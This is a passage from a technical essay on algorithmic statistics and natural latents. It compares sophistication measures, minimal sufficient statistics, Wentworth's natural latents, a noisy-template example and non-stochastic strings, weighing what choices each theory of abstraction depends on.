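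Coarse sophistication passes partly by discounting structure that saves few bits. The model "all strings of length n" uses about n − K(x) more bits than necessary, so a string that can be compressed by only 50 bits has a coarse sophistication of about 50, even if its ordinary sophistication is close to n. No string scores much more than n/2, because describing the set {x} takes K(x) bits and the smaller of K(x) and n − K(x) is at most n/2. The Ackermann model also keeps the score of ordinary strings near zero, as before.

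Antunes and colleagues mention a further objection, that a slight change in the weight of the penalty can have drastic effects. Suppose a 40,000-bit model wastes nothing and a 1,000-bit model wastes 39,000 bits. They tie if a wasted bit counts the same as a model bit. The large model wins if wasted bits count 1 per cent more, and the small one, a fortieth of the size, wins if they count 1 per cent less.

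Bauwens (2010) proposes the other repair, *m-sophistication*. It starts from a universal semimeasure m, which gives each string x a weight of roughly 2^−K(x). The weights sum to at most one, and a computer can approximate them from below by running more and more programs. Let t_k be the first moment when at most 2^−k of the total weight is still missing. The m-sophistication of x is the smallest k for which a program within s bits of the shortest program for x has output x by t_k.

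Bauwens proves that switching to another universal semimeasure raises an m-sophistication of k by at most about 2 log k bits, or 20 bits when k is 1,000. But m-sophistication is still unstable in the slack s, because raising s by a certain constant lowers m-sophistication by about n − 2 log n bits for infinitely many strings. Apart from small terms, m-sophistication lies between coarse sophistication and ordinary sophistication, and ordinary sophistication has the same instability.

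Such large drops are rare. If the slack is large enough, strings with an m-sophistication of k or more have a total weight of at most 2^(1−k), which is about two in a billion for k = 30. This is only limited reassurance, because the bound makes all high values rare, not just those that drop. Bauwens also proves that no procedure whose estimates only rise, or only fall, can approximate either m-sophistication or coarse sophistication without an error almost as large as the quantity itself.

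One can also drop code length from the definition. In *Sophistication as Randomness Deficiency*, Mota, Aaronson and colleagues define "naive sophistication" as the number of bits needed to specify a set in which the string is typical. One must still choose how typical the string has to be. Antunes and colleagues show that the version that allows some atypicality matches ordinary sophistication up to logarithmic terms, and that it is unstable too.

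### Is there a natural machine?

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers machine dependence in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights explanations by the length of their programs. According to the treatise, there is no agreed definition of a "natural" machine, and a natural way to encode things is no easier to agree on. But the choice of machine matters only for short records, and even then it hardly affects the forecast if one puts all existing scientific knowledge in front of the record.

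This is a reasonable answer for prediction, because a strange choice of machine has less influence on the predicted continuation when the record is long. It helps much less with separating structure from noise. The instability in the slack occurs even in arbitrarily long strings, and the minimal model of the combined record would include the structure of the science as well as that of the new data.

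*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds that, even for prediction, two common defences conflict. Defenders answer the objection about language dependence by noting that different machines agree in the long run, and the objection about uncomputability by appealing to computable approximations. These answers are incompatible because no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the ideal predictor does. Algorithmic statistics has a similar problem, since its guarantees concern K, whereas de Rooij and Vitányi's denoising experiments depended on one particular compressor.

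### Who chooses the variables?

Natural latents do not require a reference machine, but someone has to choose the variables. With three fair coin tosses, A, B and C, the natural latent between the pairs (A, B) and (A, C) is A, because A can be recovered from either pair and the pairs are independent given A. If the variables are instead (A, B) and (B, C), the natural latent is B, and if they are A and (B, C), it is empty, even though the coins and their distribution have not changed.

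For everyday concepts, this raises a problem of circularity. We might look for what dogs have in common by starting from a collection of dogs, but whoever assembled it must already have had the concept. Wentworth proposes solving for the collection and the concept together, as clustering algorithms do. Suppose we want to split the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 into two groups so that every number is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. The only solution is to group 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, which gives averages of 1.5 and 9.5. The answer is therefore not arbitrary, even though the groups and their averages define each other.

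The answer depends on what one measures. Suppose four animals weigh 10 or 12 kilograms and are 50 or 53 centimetres long, in all four combinations. In those units, the two tightest groups are the short animals and the long ones, but with weight in grams, they are the light and the heavy animals. Natural latents don't change with the units, but they do change with the list of features.

Wentworth expects the choice of features to matter little for real kinds, because dogs resemble one another in fur, bark, anatomy and genome, and almost any selection of these features would separate them from cats. This is plausible for animals, but a critic can still say that we picked fur and bark from endless possible features because we already knew what dogs are like. Wentworth's expectation is an empirical conjecture, and the theorem on natural latents doesn't prove it.

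### A latent for every subset

Even with the features fixed, the theory may allow too many concepts. A set of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets, and in many of them the dogs have something in common besides being dogs. If each subset has its own natural latent, the theory can't explain why people have the concept "dog" and not a concept for some particular group of seven dogs.

Taken literally, the objection confuses coincidence with redundancy. Redundancy depends on what each part would reveal in every case, not on what the parts happened to share in one case. If three dogs picked at random all turn out to be grey, greyness is not a natural latent between them, because under the distribution the colour of one doesn't determine the colour of the others.

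The objection still applies to groups that someone selects by their traits. All grey dogs with three legs predictably share both features, so "dog, grey, three-legged" should be about as good a latent for them as "dog" is for dogs in general. If a category can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no traits, there are 3^10, or 59,049, such categories, and no observer needs all of them.

A defender can reply that the choice of group is arbitrary but the latent is not, since any observer who considers the same group will find the same latent. Most of these categories are also useless. Knowing that a dog is a beagle reveals a great deal about it, but knowing that it is grey and has three legs reveals little else. Excluding the useless categories is sensible, but it requires a standard of usefulness that mediation and redundancy don't contain.

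Some groups have the opposite problem and lack a latent. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the breeds studies two beagles and a poodle. The beagles share details that the poodle lacks, so they aren't independent of each other given what all three dogs have in common. One proposal is a hierarchy in which each breed has a latent and "dog" is the latent between the breeds. Eisenstat's condensation allows for this by tagging latents with the observables that share them.

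Individual dogs are also poor variables because a dog that has lost a leg, for example, doesn't reveal that dogs usually have four. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the general properties of dogs as a latent between large random groups of perhaps a thousand dogs, so one must also choose the group size.

### Structure that no single part contains

A single atom could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so the information that an animal is a dog is not redundant across its atoms, although the atoms together determine it. Similarly, even a large component of a precisely engineered machine may provide no information about what the whole machine is doing, because an arm can be in the same position during two different operations. Researchers call information synergistic when it is available from the parts together but not from any one part, and many interesting abstractions seem to be of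 this kind.

This case poses no special difficulty for the algorithmic view. Take a string made of two random blocks and a third block that marks the positions where they differ. Any two blocks are independent, but the set of all strings built this way is a simple model that shortens the description by a third. The model describes the whole string, so no part needs to reveal the rule on its own.

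When natural latents over one set of variables miss a desired concept, the obvious response is to use other variables. Large chunks of tissue identify a dog, and so does any chunk that contains its DNA. The variables can also be the whole animal at different moments, since every frame of a film shows that it is a dog. Another suggestion is to go up in steps, abstracting molecules from atoms and larger structures from molecules. These approaches work in many cases, but each amounts to finding a division of the world in which the desired concept is redundant.

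A more principled idea is to relax redundancy by requiring only that most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms reveal the latent. Wentworth regards this as an active problem, because codes exist in which any 2 per cent of the pieces reveal a message while any smaller number reveals nothing. He has suggested that such codes need absurdly large pieces, so a limit on the size of the variables might exclude them. The most direct constructions do need large pieces, but Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme can spread a 20-bit message over a million pieces of only 20 bits each. A limit on size would therefore have to be very strict, and some other condition will probably be needed instead.

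### Coarse-graining the gas

Wentworth's favourite example is an isolated gas. After a short time, its energy, volume and number of particles summarise everything that any observer, human or alien, can use to predict it. Sceptics replied in 2026 that physicists arrive at such variables by coarse-graining, which means treating many exact states as one, and that the laws of motion don't determine how to group the states.

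Part of the reply is that entropy depends on a choice that is fairly harmless. The exact states of a classical gas form a continuum, so counting them requires dividing the possible positions and momenta into cells of some chosen size. Halving the width of every cell adds one bit per coordinate, or six bits per molecule, to the entropy of every large-scale state, and leaves the differences in entropy between those states unchanged.

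A more serious choice is the precision of measurement, because it affects what the natural latent is. In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated gas at one moment determines its exact state at every other moment, so the natural latent between two such states is the complete state of all the molecules. Energy becomes the latent only if observers round their measurements, because collisions then amplify the rounding errors until little besides energy can be predicted. Every physical observer has limited precision, so agreement on energy is very wide, but energy is the right summary partly because observers share this limitation.

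Distant chunks of gas at a single moment make a stronger example, because even an exact measurement of one does not determine the other. Here the coarse-graining enters through the distribution. The laws of motion preserve the entropy of the exact distribution over the gas's states, so if the gas starts far from equilibrium, the equilibrium distribution must be an approximation that drops fine detail. The approximation is excellent for comparing two chunks, but observers must still share it before the theorem applies to them.

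Temperature is also not the same function of the parts in every system. In a dilute gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the radiation in a hot cavity has a temperature and no molecules. The definition of a natural latent allows for this, because each system may have its own latent and its own way of determining the latent from a part. However, the definition does not explain why the single concept of temperature covers both systems.

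Sceptics also question the evidence that separately trained neural networks converge on similar features. Most of these networks learn from photographs and text that people made with human instruments at a human scale. Their agreement may reflect the shared data and training methods as much as the structure of the world. The broader claim that most minds will find the same latents depends on this evidence, though the translation theorem doesn't.

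The algorithmic view sometimes relies on coarse-graining too, as with the blurred pictures of coffee and cream. In *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, Aaronson concedes that he should have included coarse-graining in his first account of the cup, and that it would probably make a proof easier. He chose sophistication mainly because it was more general. Both versions require a choice that the cup does not determine, either the scale of the blurring or the slack allowed in sophistication.

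The table lists what someone must supply before each theory gives an answer. All the algorithmic entries also require a way of encoding the object as a string.

| Theory | What someone must supply | What another choice can change |
|---|---|---|
| Structure function | Reference machine, class of models that halt | The curve, by a constant or logarithmic shift |
| Minimal sufficient statistic | The same, plus the slack | The model, from almost the whole string to almost nothing |
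| Coarse sophistication | The same, with a weight for wasted bits in place of the slack | Which of two nearly tied models wins |
| m-sophistication | Universal semimeasure, slack | The value, greatly with the slack but little with the semimeasure |
| Natural latents | Variables, shared distribution, tolerance for error | Which latent exists, or whether one exists |
| Natural latents between strings | Division into records, reference machine, background knowledge, tolerance for error | The groups of records and what they share |
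| Condensation | Variables, shared distribution, rule for fetching latents | How the information is split into latents |
| Epiplexity | Ensemble, reference machine, time limit | Whether a regularity counts as structure or noise |

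## Whether an abstraction needs an ensemble

An algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic is defined for a single string, whereas a natural latent, in its original form, is defined for a joint distribution and so depends on outcomes that never occurred as well as the one that did. Anyone explaining a single novel or a single universe must decide whether those other outcomes matter.

### The case for one object and the case for many

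Kolmogorov argued against the ensemble with the example of *War and Peace*. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, he asks whether it is reasonable to include the book in a set of "possible novels" and to postulate a probability distribution over that set. He also mentions an alternative, which is to treat the book's scenes as a random sequence whose dependences die out within a few pages. The first approach relies on a set that nobody has observed, while the second needs only the book but ignores the connections between distant chapters, which make up much of the plot.

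Gács and colleagues objected that averages can also mislead about an individual case. An error of 100,000 bits that occurs once in a million runs adds only a tenth of a bit to the average. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a statistic can be nearly sufficient on average and still fail badly for one rare string.

The argument for the ensemble is that a single case may not show what it has in common with others. Supporters of the algorithmic view partly concede this. In *Algorithmic Statistics: Forty Years Later*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) begin with an unrepeatable experiment in which a device that nobody understands produces one string, but they admit that such experiments are rare. People usually know something about the device, they can often repeat the experiment or build a similar device, and they may care more about next month's oil price than about a good model of past prices.

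### Where the two kinds of sufficiency agree

The two approaches agree more closely than their starting points suggest. Let S be a statistic that sorts all strings of each length into classes, as the count of ones does, and let S(x) be the class that contains x. Suppose the two-part code K(S(x)) + log |S(x)| never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that S is then nearly sufficient in Fisher's sense, on average. For every computable distribution f,

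| E[ log |S(x)| − log 1/f(x|S(x)) ] | ≤ c_f,

where E is the average over strings drawn from f, and f(x|S(x)) is the probability of x within its class. The bound c_f is roughly K(f), the complexity of the distribution, and doesn't grow with the length of the data. On average, then, the members of a class are close to equally likely, whichever distribution produced them.

The proof uses the fact that the entropy of the data is the entropy of the class plus the average entropy that remains within the class. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands on one a quarter of the time, the entropy is 811.3 bits, of which 5.8 come from the number of ones and 805.5 from their order. The two-part code likewise has one part for the class and one for the data within it, and by Shannon's bound neither part can be shorter on average than the matching part of the entropy. But the whole code is about as long as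 K(x), whose average exceeds the entropy by at most about K(f). On average, then, each part can exceed its matching part of the entropy by at most about K(f).

As stated, the theorem's condition is too strong to be useful. Printing the first member of a class takes only a few more bits than describing the class, so a class whose members all met the condition could have only a bounded number of members. But the proof uses the condition only on average over f, and for coin tosses the count of ones meets this weaker condition. The bound also depends on the distribution. A single bound for a family requires a limit on the complexity of its members, and only finitely many distributions fall below any such limit.

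Gács and colleagues prove that the related results mentioned earlier hold with high probability, rather than on average. If a computable statistic is sufficient in the probabilistic sense, the chance that it loses more than some multiple of k bits about the parameter is at most 1/k. The converse requires the exceptions to have a total probability of at most about 1/n for data of n bits, because a single exception can lose about n bits and more frequent ones would make the average loss too large.

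### What one sample reveals about its source

A distribution P is almost always a well-fitting model of a single string sampled from it. The randomness deficiency of a string x in P is log 1/P(x) − K(x|P), by analogy with the definition for sets. Vereshchagin and Shen show that when x is sampled from P, its deficiency exceeds c with probability at most 2^−c, up to a constant factor, because the average of 2 to the power of the deficiency over such samples is at most about one. For c = 20, the bound is about one in a million.

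P can fit the sample well without being sufficient, because it may contain information that the sample lacks. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's method for removing such foreign information, which the mask of 500 positions illustrated, also works here, so a string sampled from P almost certainly has a sufficient model no more complex than P, up to logarithmic terms. A simple random source therefore almost never produces a non-stochastic string. Vereshchagin and Shen consider it a philosophical question whether such strings occur in the real world.

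This result favours the single-object view, since one sample from a simple law is enough to guarantee a simple sufficient model. But it sets only an upper limit on the model's complexity. The simplest sufficient model may be much simpler than the law, in which case it treats part of the law as noise.

### A template and its noisy copies

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and writes down the result as a template, t. A faulty copier makes 100 copies of t, flipping each copied bit with probability 0.1. Let x be the string of all 100,000 copied bits, and suppose the copier flipped 10,000 of them, the expected number.

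Each copied bit contributes 0.1 log 10 + 0.9 log (10/9), or about 0.469 bits of noise, so the whole string has about 46,900 bits of noise. Adding the template brings the total to about 47,900 bits, which is close to K(x) for nearly every such string. The table compares five models, with "about 0" meaning a few dozen bits, enough to state numbers such as 1,000 and 100. This is within the error term, since log n is about 17.

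| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000-bit strings | about 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Noisy copies of some template | about 0 | 47,900 | 47,900 |
| Noisy copies of some template, with these flips in the first two copies | 938 | 46,962 | 47,900 |
| Noisy copies of t | 1,000 | 46,900 | 47,900 |
| x alone | 47,900 | 0 | 47,900 |

Every model except the set of all strings is sufficient. The simplest sufficient model, "noisy copies of some template", is the minimal sufficient statistic, so the index encodes both the template and the noise.

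The structure function doesn't single out the template either. It falls from 100,000 to 47,900 almost at once and then follows the sufficiency line all the way down, with no distinguishing feature at 1,000 bits. Using 938 bits to describe the accidental flips in the first two copies is just as efficient as using 1,000 to describe the template. Making more copies doesn't help, because the template takes 1,000 bits whether it is in the model or in the index.

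Two laws could have produced x. The first always copies t, and describing it takes about 1,000 bits because the description must include t. The second tosses coins to make a new template and then copies that, and describing it takes only a few dozen bits. The string x is a typical sample from both. If a factory has used t for every product since it opened, the first law describes the factory better, but nothing in x distinguishes the two laws.

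Grünwald and Vitányi's theorem allows this disagreement. Let f be the law that always copies t, and let S sort strings by how many bits differ from the template obtained by majority vote at each position. The class of x has about 2^47,900 members, but under f nearly all the probability within this class falls on about 2^46,900 of them, the noisy copies of t. The two code lengths therefore differ by 1,000 bits. The theorem allows a difference of about K(f), which is also 1,000 bits. This constant is negligible for long data, but it is large enough to contain the whole template.

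### Why the copies have to be grouped

Natural latents require a distribution, so we take the template to be uniformly random over all 2^1000 possibilities. The copies are the observables. Given the template, the flips in different copies are independent, so the template mediates between the copies exactly.

However, single copies fail the redundancy condition. Each copy looks like 1,000 coin tosses and leaves 469 bits of the template uncertain, and any two copies share only about 320 bits. For two single copies, the translation theorem guarantees only that another observer's mediator determines the template to within 469 + 469 = 938 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a 1,000-bit template. The other observer could, for example, use the first copy as the mediator.

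Wentworth and Lorell group the rolls of a die to improve their error bound. For the template, grouping determines whether a good natural latent exists at all.

| Copies in each group | Number of groups | Bits of the template that one group leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 469 |
| 2 | 50 | 258 |
| 5 | 20 | 43 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2 | less than 0.00000001 |

With two groups of 50, the template is a nearly perfect natural latent. It works better than the bias of Carol's coin because a template has a finite number of bits, which enough copies can determine completely, whereas the bias is a real number.

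How the copies are grouped matters fairly little. If an observer's latent makes all 100 copies independent of one another, it also makes any two groups of 50 independent. By the theorem, the latent therefore determines the template, even if the observer never considered grouping the copies. Splitting each copy by position does change the answer. If one variable contains the first 500 positions of every copy and the other contains the last 500, the two share no information and the natural latent is empty.

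The version for individual strings gives the same result without the distribution. Let the two strings be the two groups of 50 copies, with 5,000 flips in each group. Describing the latent t takes 1,000 bits, and describing each group given t takes about 23,450, so one group takes about 24,450 bits and both together take about 47,900. Both totals are minimal, up to the logarithmic terms, so t satisfies mediation and redundancy. A short program can recover t from either group by majority vote, with about a two in a billion chance that any of these votes goes wrong. The string version also fails for single copies, as it did for the source with two biased coins and one toss per position.

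An ensemble therefore combines a probability distribution with a division into at least two parts that share something. Both versions of natural latents need the division, but the string version doesn't need the distribution.

### The law and the shared content

As with the recipe that two glasses shared, the minimal sufficient statistic gives only the law, here "noisy copies of some template", while the natural latent gives the shared content. Which is the better abstraction depends on what it has to replace. The law is what someone needs to know what sort of machine produced the file, but someone who has thrown the file away and expects another copy from the same template needs the template as well. Algorithmic statistics classes the template as noise, yet adding it to the law shortens the description of the next copy from 1,000 bits to 469.

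While the file is available, the law is enough for prediction, because a forecaster who knows it can work out the template from the earlier copies. The example is therefore consistent with the earlier result about forecasting. The minimal model works well for predicting x bit by bit, but it is not a good summary of x for predicting other strings.

Milovanov's extension of algorithmic statistics to several examples moves the template into the model, as it did the recipe. Even single copies are enough here, because no example has to reveal the common set on its own. The set must be wide enough to contain the copy with the most flips, which brings the total to about 55,000 bits, still far below the 100,000 bits needed with the set of all 1,000-bit strings.

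The example causes trouble for definitions that assume a minimal model contains repeated content. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, a block of code that occurs once in each half of a program moves into the library of the whole, and that function counts as new structure. But if the block is 500 random bits, another model contains only the fact that the same block occurs in both places, and the index supplies the block's content once. The total code length is the same apart from small overheads, and the definition selects the simplest of the models with the shortest code, which is this one. New structure then falls from about 520 bits to the few dozen needed to locate the repetition. For the two groups of copies, it is near zero, although they share 1,000 bits.

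The paper ignores such overheads by assuming that the differences that matter are larger. Here the two models hardly differ in total length, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the content counts as part of the model. One way to keep it there is to restrict the class of models. The grammars in the paper's string experiments do this, because a grammar can shorten a repeated passage only by writing it out in a rule. Real code is also less arbitrary than random bits, so some of a repeated function may belong in the model for other reasons. But the intuition that a library holds whatever is repeated depends on a restricted class of models and doesn't hold for minimal sufficient statistics in general.

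We could also describe the template separately. *Orbits as Strong Models* divides a description into a hypothesis, which sorts all strings into classes, a statement of which class contains x, and the position of x within that class. For the copies, the hypothesis could be "sort by majority template and number of flips", which takes a few dozen bits. Naming the class takes about 1,000 more bits, and the remaining 46,900 are noise. This division allows the middle part to contain the template but doesn't require it to. A hypothesis that sorted strings by the flips in their first two copies would put accidental details there instead. To exclude that hypothesis, we would need a condition such as redundancy, which those flips fail because they can't be inferred from the other copies.

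### Probability as one observer's uncertainty

A defender of natural latents can keep the distribution without claiming that many worlds or many templates exist. Wentworth does this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The host, Daniel Filan, asks where probabilities could come from if physics is deterministic, and Wentworth answers that they come from the observer. On a billiard table, as in the gas, collisions amplify measurement errors. Each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction, so an observer with an instrument a million times more precise could track the balls for only about 20 more collisions.

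Observers are also part of the world they observe. A person has far too few atoms to record the state of everything else, unless everything else has a very simple structure. Many different states of the world must therefore leave the person in the same state, and the distribution represents the ones the person can't rule out.

Filan suggests that the world may have such a structure, since physicists believe the universe began in a low-entropy state, which might have a short description. The interview doesn't settle the point, but on the bounded-observer view, a short description of the whole universe doesn't reduce the uncertainty of someone who can't find it or run it.

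On this reading, the factory could have had only one template. The 2^1000 possibilities describe the uncertainty of someone who hasn't seen it, so nobody has to imagine a population of factories. Similarly, a distribution for *War and Peace* would describe a reader's expectations, although nobody knows how to write that distribution down.

The drawback, as with the temperature of the gas, is that the abstraction changes with what the observer knows. For the same copies, the natural latent between the two groups contains 1,000 bits for someone who knows nothing about the template, one bit for someone with a catalogue that lists only two possible templates, and none for the template's designer, and all three are correct. The catalogue owner doesn't need to group the copies, because a single copy is enough to tell two random templates apart.

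Wentworth's account allows an outside check on an observer's probabilities. Someone else can measure the billiard balls to the nanometre and score the observer's guesses against the results, which shows how much information the observer had. The check can expose bad guesses, but the designer and the catalogue owner would still differ in how uncertain they are.

Wentworth says that the probabilistic theory handles mathematical concepts such as "group" and "field" very badly, though he expects it to generalise once a suitable mathematical language is available. The difficulty arises because a theorem's truth doesn't vary between outcomes. Algorithmic statistics applies without difficulty to an object that could not have been otherwise, such as the digits of π.

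One could also try to restore objectivity by giving every observer the same initial distribution, and the obvious candidate is the universal semimeasure m from the definition of m-sophistication. Because m gives x a weight of roughly 2^−K(x), algorithmic statistics in a sense has its own ensemble, the possible outputs of a universal machine run on coin tosses. An observer who starts from m gives a random template a probability of roughly 2^−1000, much as in the example. The choice of reference machine changes these probabilities by at most a constant factor, but nobody can compute them. Also, m fixes only the observers' initial distribution, and the designer and the catalogue owner have since learned different things.

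## What a minimal sufficient statistic tells about its object

The minimal sufficient statistic of the noisy copies omits the template, which distinguishes that file from the others the same kind of copier could have produced. That statistic takes only a few dozen bits. Some strings have minimal sufficient statistics of 50,000 bits, which is enough room for a lot of information specific to the string. But the information in these large statistics is about which computer programs halt, and it is nearly the same for all strings whose statistics have that size.

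### Strings that no simple model explains

In 1981 Kolmogorov gave his Moscow seminar a definition of data that a statistician can explain. In its present form, a string x is *(a, b)-stochastic* if some finite set S contains x and satisfies

K(S) ≤ a and δ(x|S) ≤ b.

In other words, x has a model that takes at most a bits to describe and in which x is at most b bits less random than a typical member. Informally, an n-bit string is stochastic if a and b can both be of order log n. A record of n coin tosses and a string of n zeros are both stochastic. The model for the first is the set of all n-bit strings, and the model for the second is the set containing only that string.

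Every n-bit string is (a, b)-stochastic if a + b exceeds n by a large enough multiple of log n, because we can cut the set of all n-bit strings into 2^a blocks of 2^b strings. For smaller values, some n-bit strings may not be (a, b)-stochastic. This is easy to prove when 2a + b is less than n by a similar margin. The sets with complexity at most a and at most 2^(a+b) members contain at most about 2^(2a+b) strings in total, so some n-bit string is in none of them. Let u be the alphabetically first such string. To compute u, we only need to know which program of at most a bits runs longest before halting, since every other program of that size that ever halts will have halted by then. So K(u) is at most about a. But any model of u with complexity at most a has more than 2^(a+b) members, so u is more than about b bits simpler than a typical member.

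For strings of a million bits, the argument works with a and b both equal to 333,000. Vereshchagin and Shen's 2016 survey gives a sharper result: strings of length n that are not (a, b)-stochastic exist whenever a + b is less than n by a multiple of log n. The extreme cases are *antistochastic* strings, for which no model much simpler than the string gives a description shorter than a plain copy.

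If an antistochastic string x of length n has complexity k, any k of its bits determine all the others, given a hint of about log n bits. The set of all strings that agree with x in those k positions is a model of x with 2^(n−k) members. If we remove the foreign information from this model, as Vereshchagin and Vitányi do, we get a model of the same size whose complexity equals the amount of information the first model shares with x. But x has no model of that size with complexity much below k. The k known bits and their positions therefore share k bits of information with x, which is all the information x has.

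### A string's place in a list

The definition requires a program that prints all the members of S and then halts. Without the halting requirement, every string would be stochastic, because a very short program can list all strings of complexity at most m without indicating that the list is complete. A string's position in that list gives another way to draw the structure function, even though the list isn't an acceptable model.

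The list is produced by running all programs of up to m bits in parallel and writing down each new string that one of them prints. Let N_m be the number of strings on the complete list, which is about 2^m. No program much shorter than m bits can print N_m, because anyone who knows N_m can wait until the list has that many entries and then name a string that isn't on it. Any such string has a complexity greater than m.

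The order of the list depends on details such as how the programs take turns, but the number of strings after x hardly does. Suppose that 2^r strings follow x in one version of the list and 2^s in another. The first m − r bits of N_m are enough to run the first version until it has included x. We can then run the second version until it contains all the strings found so far. At most 2^s strings remain, and counting them takes s bits. This describes N_m in about m − r + s bits, so s can't be much smaller than r. Exchanging the two versions shows that r can't be much smaller than s either.

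To find how many strings follow x, draw the line i + j = m on the plot of the structure function, with the model's complexity i across and its log-size j up. If the line crosses the curve at height j, about 2^j strings follow x, up to a factor that is a power of n. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose x has a model S of complexity i and log-size j. All its members have complexity at most about m, so we can run the list until it contains all of them. If far fewer than 2^j strings remained, we could describe N_m by S and the number of remaining strings, in fewer than i + j bits.
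- Suppose 2^j strings follow x. Cut the list into blocks of 2^j strings. The block that contains x is complete, and there are only about 2^i blocks, so the block's number takes i bits. This block is therefore a model of x with complexity i and log-size j.

### Astronomically long running times

The same curve also records how the shortest program for x gets shorter as the time limit is relaxed. Let B(i) be the longest running time of any program of at most i bits that eventually halts. This function grows faster than any computable function. If K^t(x) is again the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, then

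K^B(i)(x) = h_x(i) + i,

where B(i) is the time limit and both the budget i and the value are accurate up to logarithmic terms.

In one direction, if S is a model of complexity i and log-size j, we can compute from S a time within which programs of about i + j bits print all members of S. A program of little more than i bits computes that time, so the time is at most B(i), apart from a logarithmic change in i. For the converse, we list all the strings that programs of i + j bits print within B(i) steps. Our best guess for B(i) increases at most about 2^i times as programs of up to i bits halt, so the strings arrive in about 2^i batches. After we split the large batches, each has at most 2^j strings, and the index of the batch that contains x takes about i bits.

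The table compares two strings of a million bits, each with a complexity of 600,000. One consists of 600,000 random bits followed by zeros, and the other is antistochastic.

| | Random bits, then zeros | Antistochastic string |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic | about 0 | about 600,000 |
| Deficiency in the best model of 300,000 bits | about 0 | about 400,000 |
| Strings that follow it in the list for m = 700,000 | about 2^700,000 | about 2^100,000 |
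| Shortest program that prints it within B(300,000) steps | about 600,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

The curves for two-part codes, randomness deficiency and running time agree, a result that Semenov and colleagues call the main theorem of algorithmic statistics. Kolmogorov proposed all three ideas on separate occasions, and nobody knows whether he suspected that they were equivalent.

Bennett's logical depth is a version of the third curve with the axes exchanged. He wanted to measure the value of a message by the work it saves its receiver. A table of the positions of the moon and planets for the next hundred years contains no more information than the equations and starting conditions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner the calculation. Bennett first considered the running time of the shortest program, but that time can change abruptly when a much faster program is only a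 few bits longer. The simplified definition given earlier avoids this by allowing s extra bits. In the final definition, the depth of x is the shortest running time among programs that print x and are themselves compressible by less than s bits.

When B(i) measures the time, all these versions except the first give the same curve. But this scale is far too coarse for Bennett's purpose. It counts any computation as fast if a short program can calculate its running time, so the digits of π, which Bennett considered deep, are as shallow as a string of zeros.

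### The same model for unrelated strings

The list also provides a model for every string on it. If we write N_m as a sum of powers of two and cut the list into blocks of those sizes, largest first, each string's model is the block that contains it. For example, if N_m is 13, or 1101 in binary, the blocks contain the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. The tenth string's model is the block of four, and the first two binary digits of N_m are enough to find that block.

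Vereshchagin and Shen call these blocks *standard descriptions*. Different values of m give different blocks for the same x, and all of them lie on x's structure function, up to logarithmic terms. For every model of x, some standard description is at least as good, and a short program can compute that description from the model. A model search limited to standard descriptions and their pieces would therefore lose nothing in code length or fit.

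The trouble is that the information in these blocks depends on x only through the block's complexity, i. A standard description with complexity i holds the same information as the first i bits of N_m, which hold the same information as N_i. After B(i) steps, at least about 2^(m−i) strings are still missing from the list, since otherwise N_i and a count of the missing strings would describe N_m in too few bits. Someone who knows the first i bits of N_m can wait until fewer strings than that are missing. By then every program of up to i bits that ever halts has halted, apart from a logarithmic adjustment to i. The model is thus a solution to the halting problem for programs of up to i bits.

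Minimal models that someone finds in another way have the same content. Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, states the conditions. A model A of x is *(δ, γ)-minimal* if x has no model with complexity at most K(A) − δ and log-size at most log |A| + δ + γ. Making the model δ bits simpler must therefore cost more than δ + γ bits of index. Let d(A, B) be the larger of K(A|B) and K(B|A). For some constant c, every (δ, γ)-minimal model with γ = c log(K(A) + log |A|) satisfies

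d(A, N_i) ≤ |K(A) − i| + δ + γ

for every i. If A is such a model for one string and B is such a model for another, then d(A, B) is at most of the order of |K(A) − K(B)| + δ, plus logarithmic terms. The two strings need not have anything to do with each other.

The models don't have to be sufficient for this result, but each must be at the bottom of a drop where its string's curve falls by more than one bit per added bit of model complexity. The result fails where the curve falls by exactly one bit per bit. For example, given a random string, the set of strings that share its first half and the set that share its second half have equal complexity and size, but they contain unrelated information. The result also implies nothing about very small models, such as one that gives only the number of ones in a string, because any two models of a few dozen bits are equivalent up to the logarithmic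 error term.

### Could such a string occur in nature?

A string that is not (a, b)-stochastic, with b of order log n, shares at least about a bits of information with N_n. Leonid Levin saw that this makes such strings rare. For any fixed string u, let m(x|u) be the universal weight of x when the machine receives u as input. If knowing u shortens the description of x by at least d bits, then m(x) is at most 2^−d · m(x|u). The weights m(x|u) add up to at most one, so the total weight of all such strings x is at most 2^−d. This bound is the same for every u, so the chance that coin tosses produce 100 bits of information about u is at most about 2^−100, whether u contains information about the halting problem or the text of a novel.

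This argument applies to every randomised program, including programs that may run forever and therefore have no computable distribution. Deterministic processing isn't much help in producing non-stochastic strings either. A short program that halts on every input keeps stochastic strings stochastic, because applying it to a good model of the input gives a good model of the output. A program that doesn't always halt can turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one, as when a computer runs the shortest program for an antistochastic string. But Milovanov proved that if the input is (a, b)-stochastic and the computation takes at most B(i) steps, then the output is (max(a, i), b)-stochastic, up to logarithmic terms. Programs of a few hundred bits can run for far longer than the age of the universe, so i is small for any physical process.

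This is good evidence against non-stochastic data in nature, provided that natural processes involve only computation and random coin tosses. Observation is unlikely to settle the question. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015) point out in *Algorithmic statistics revisited* that nobody can be certain a model is adequate, because someone may later find a regularity it misses.

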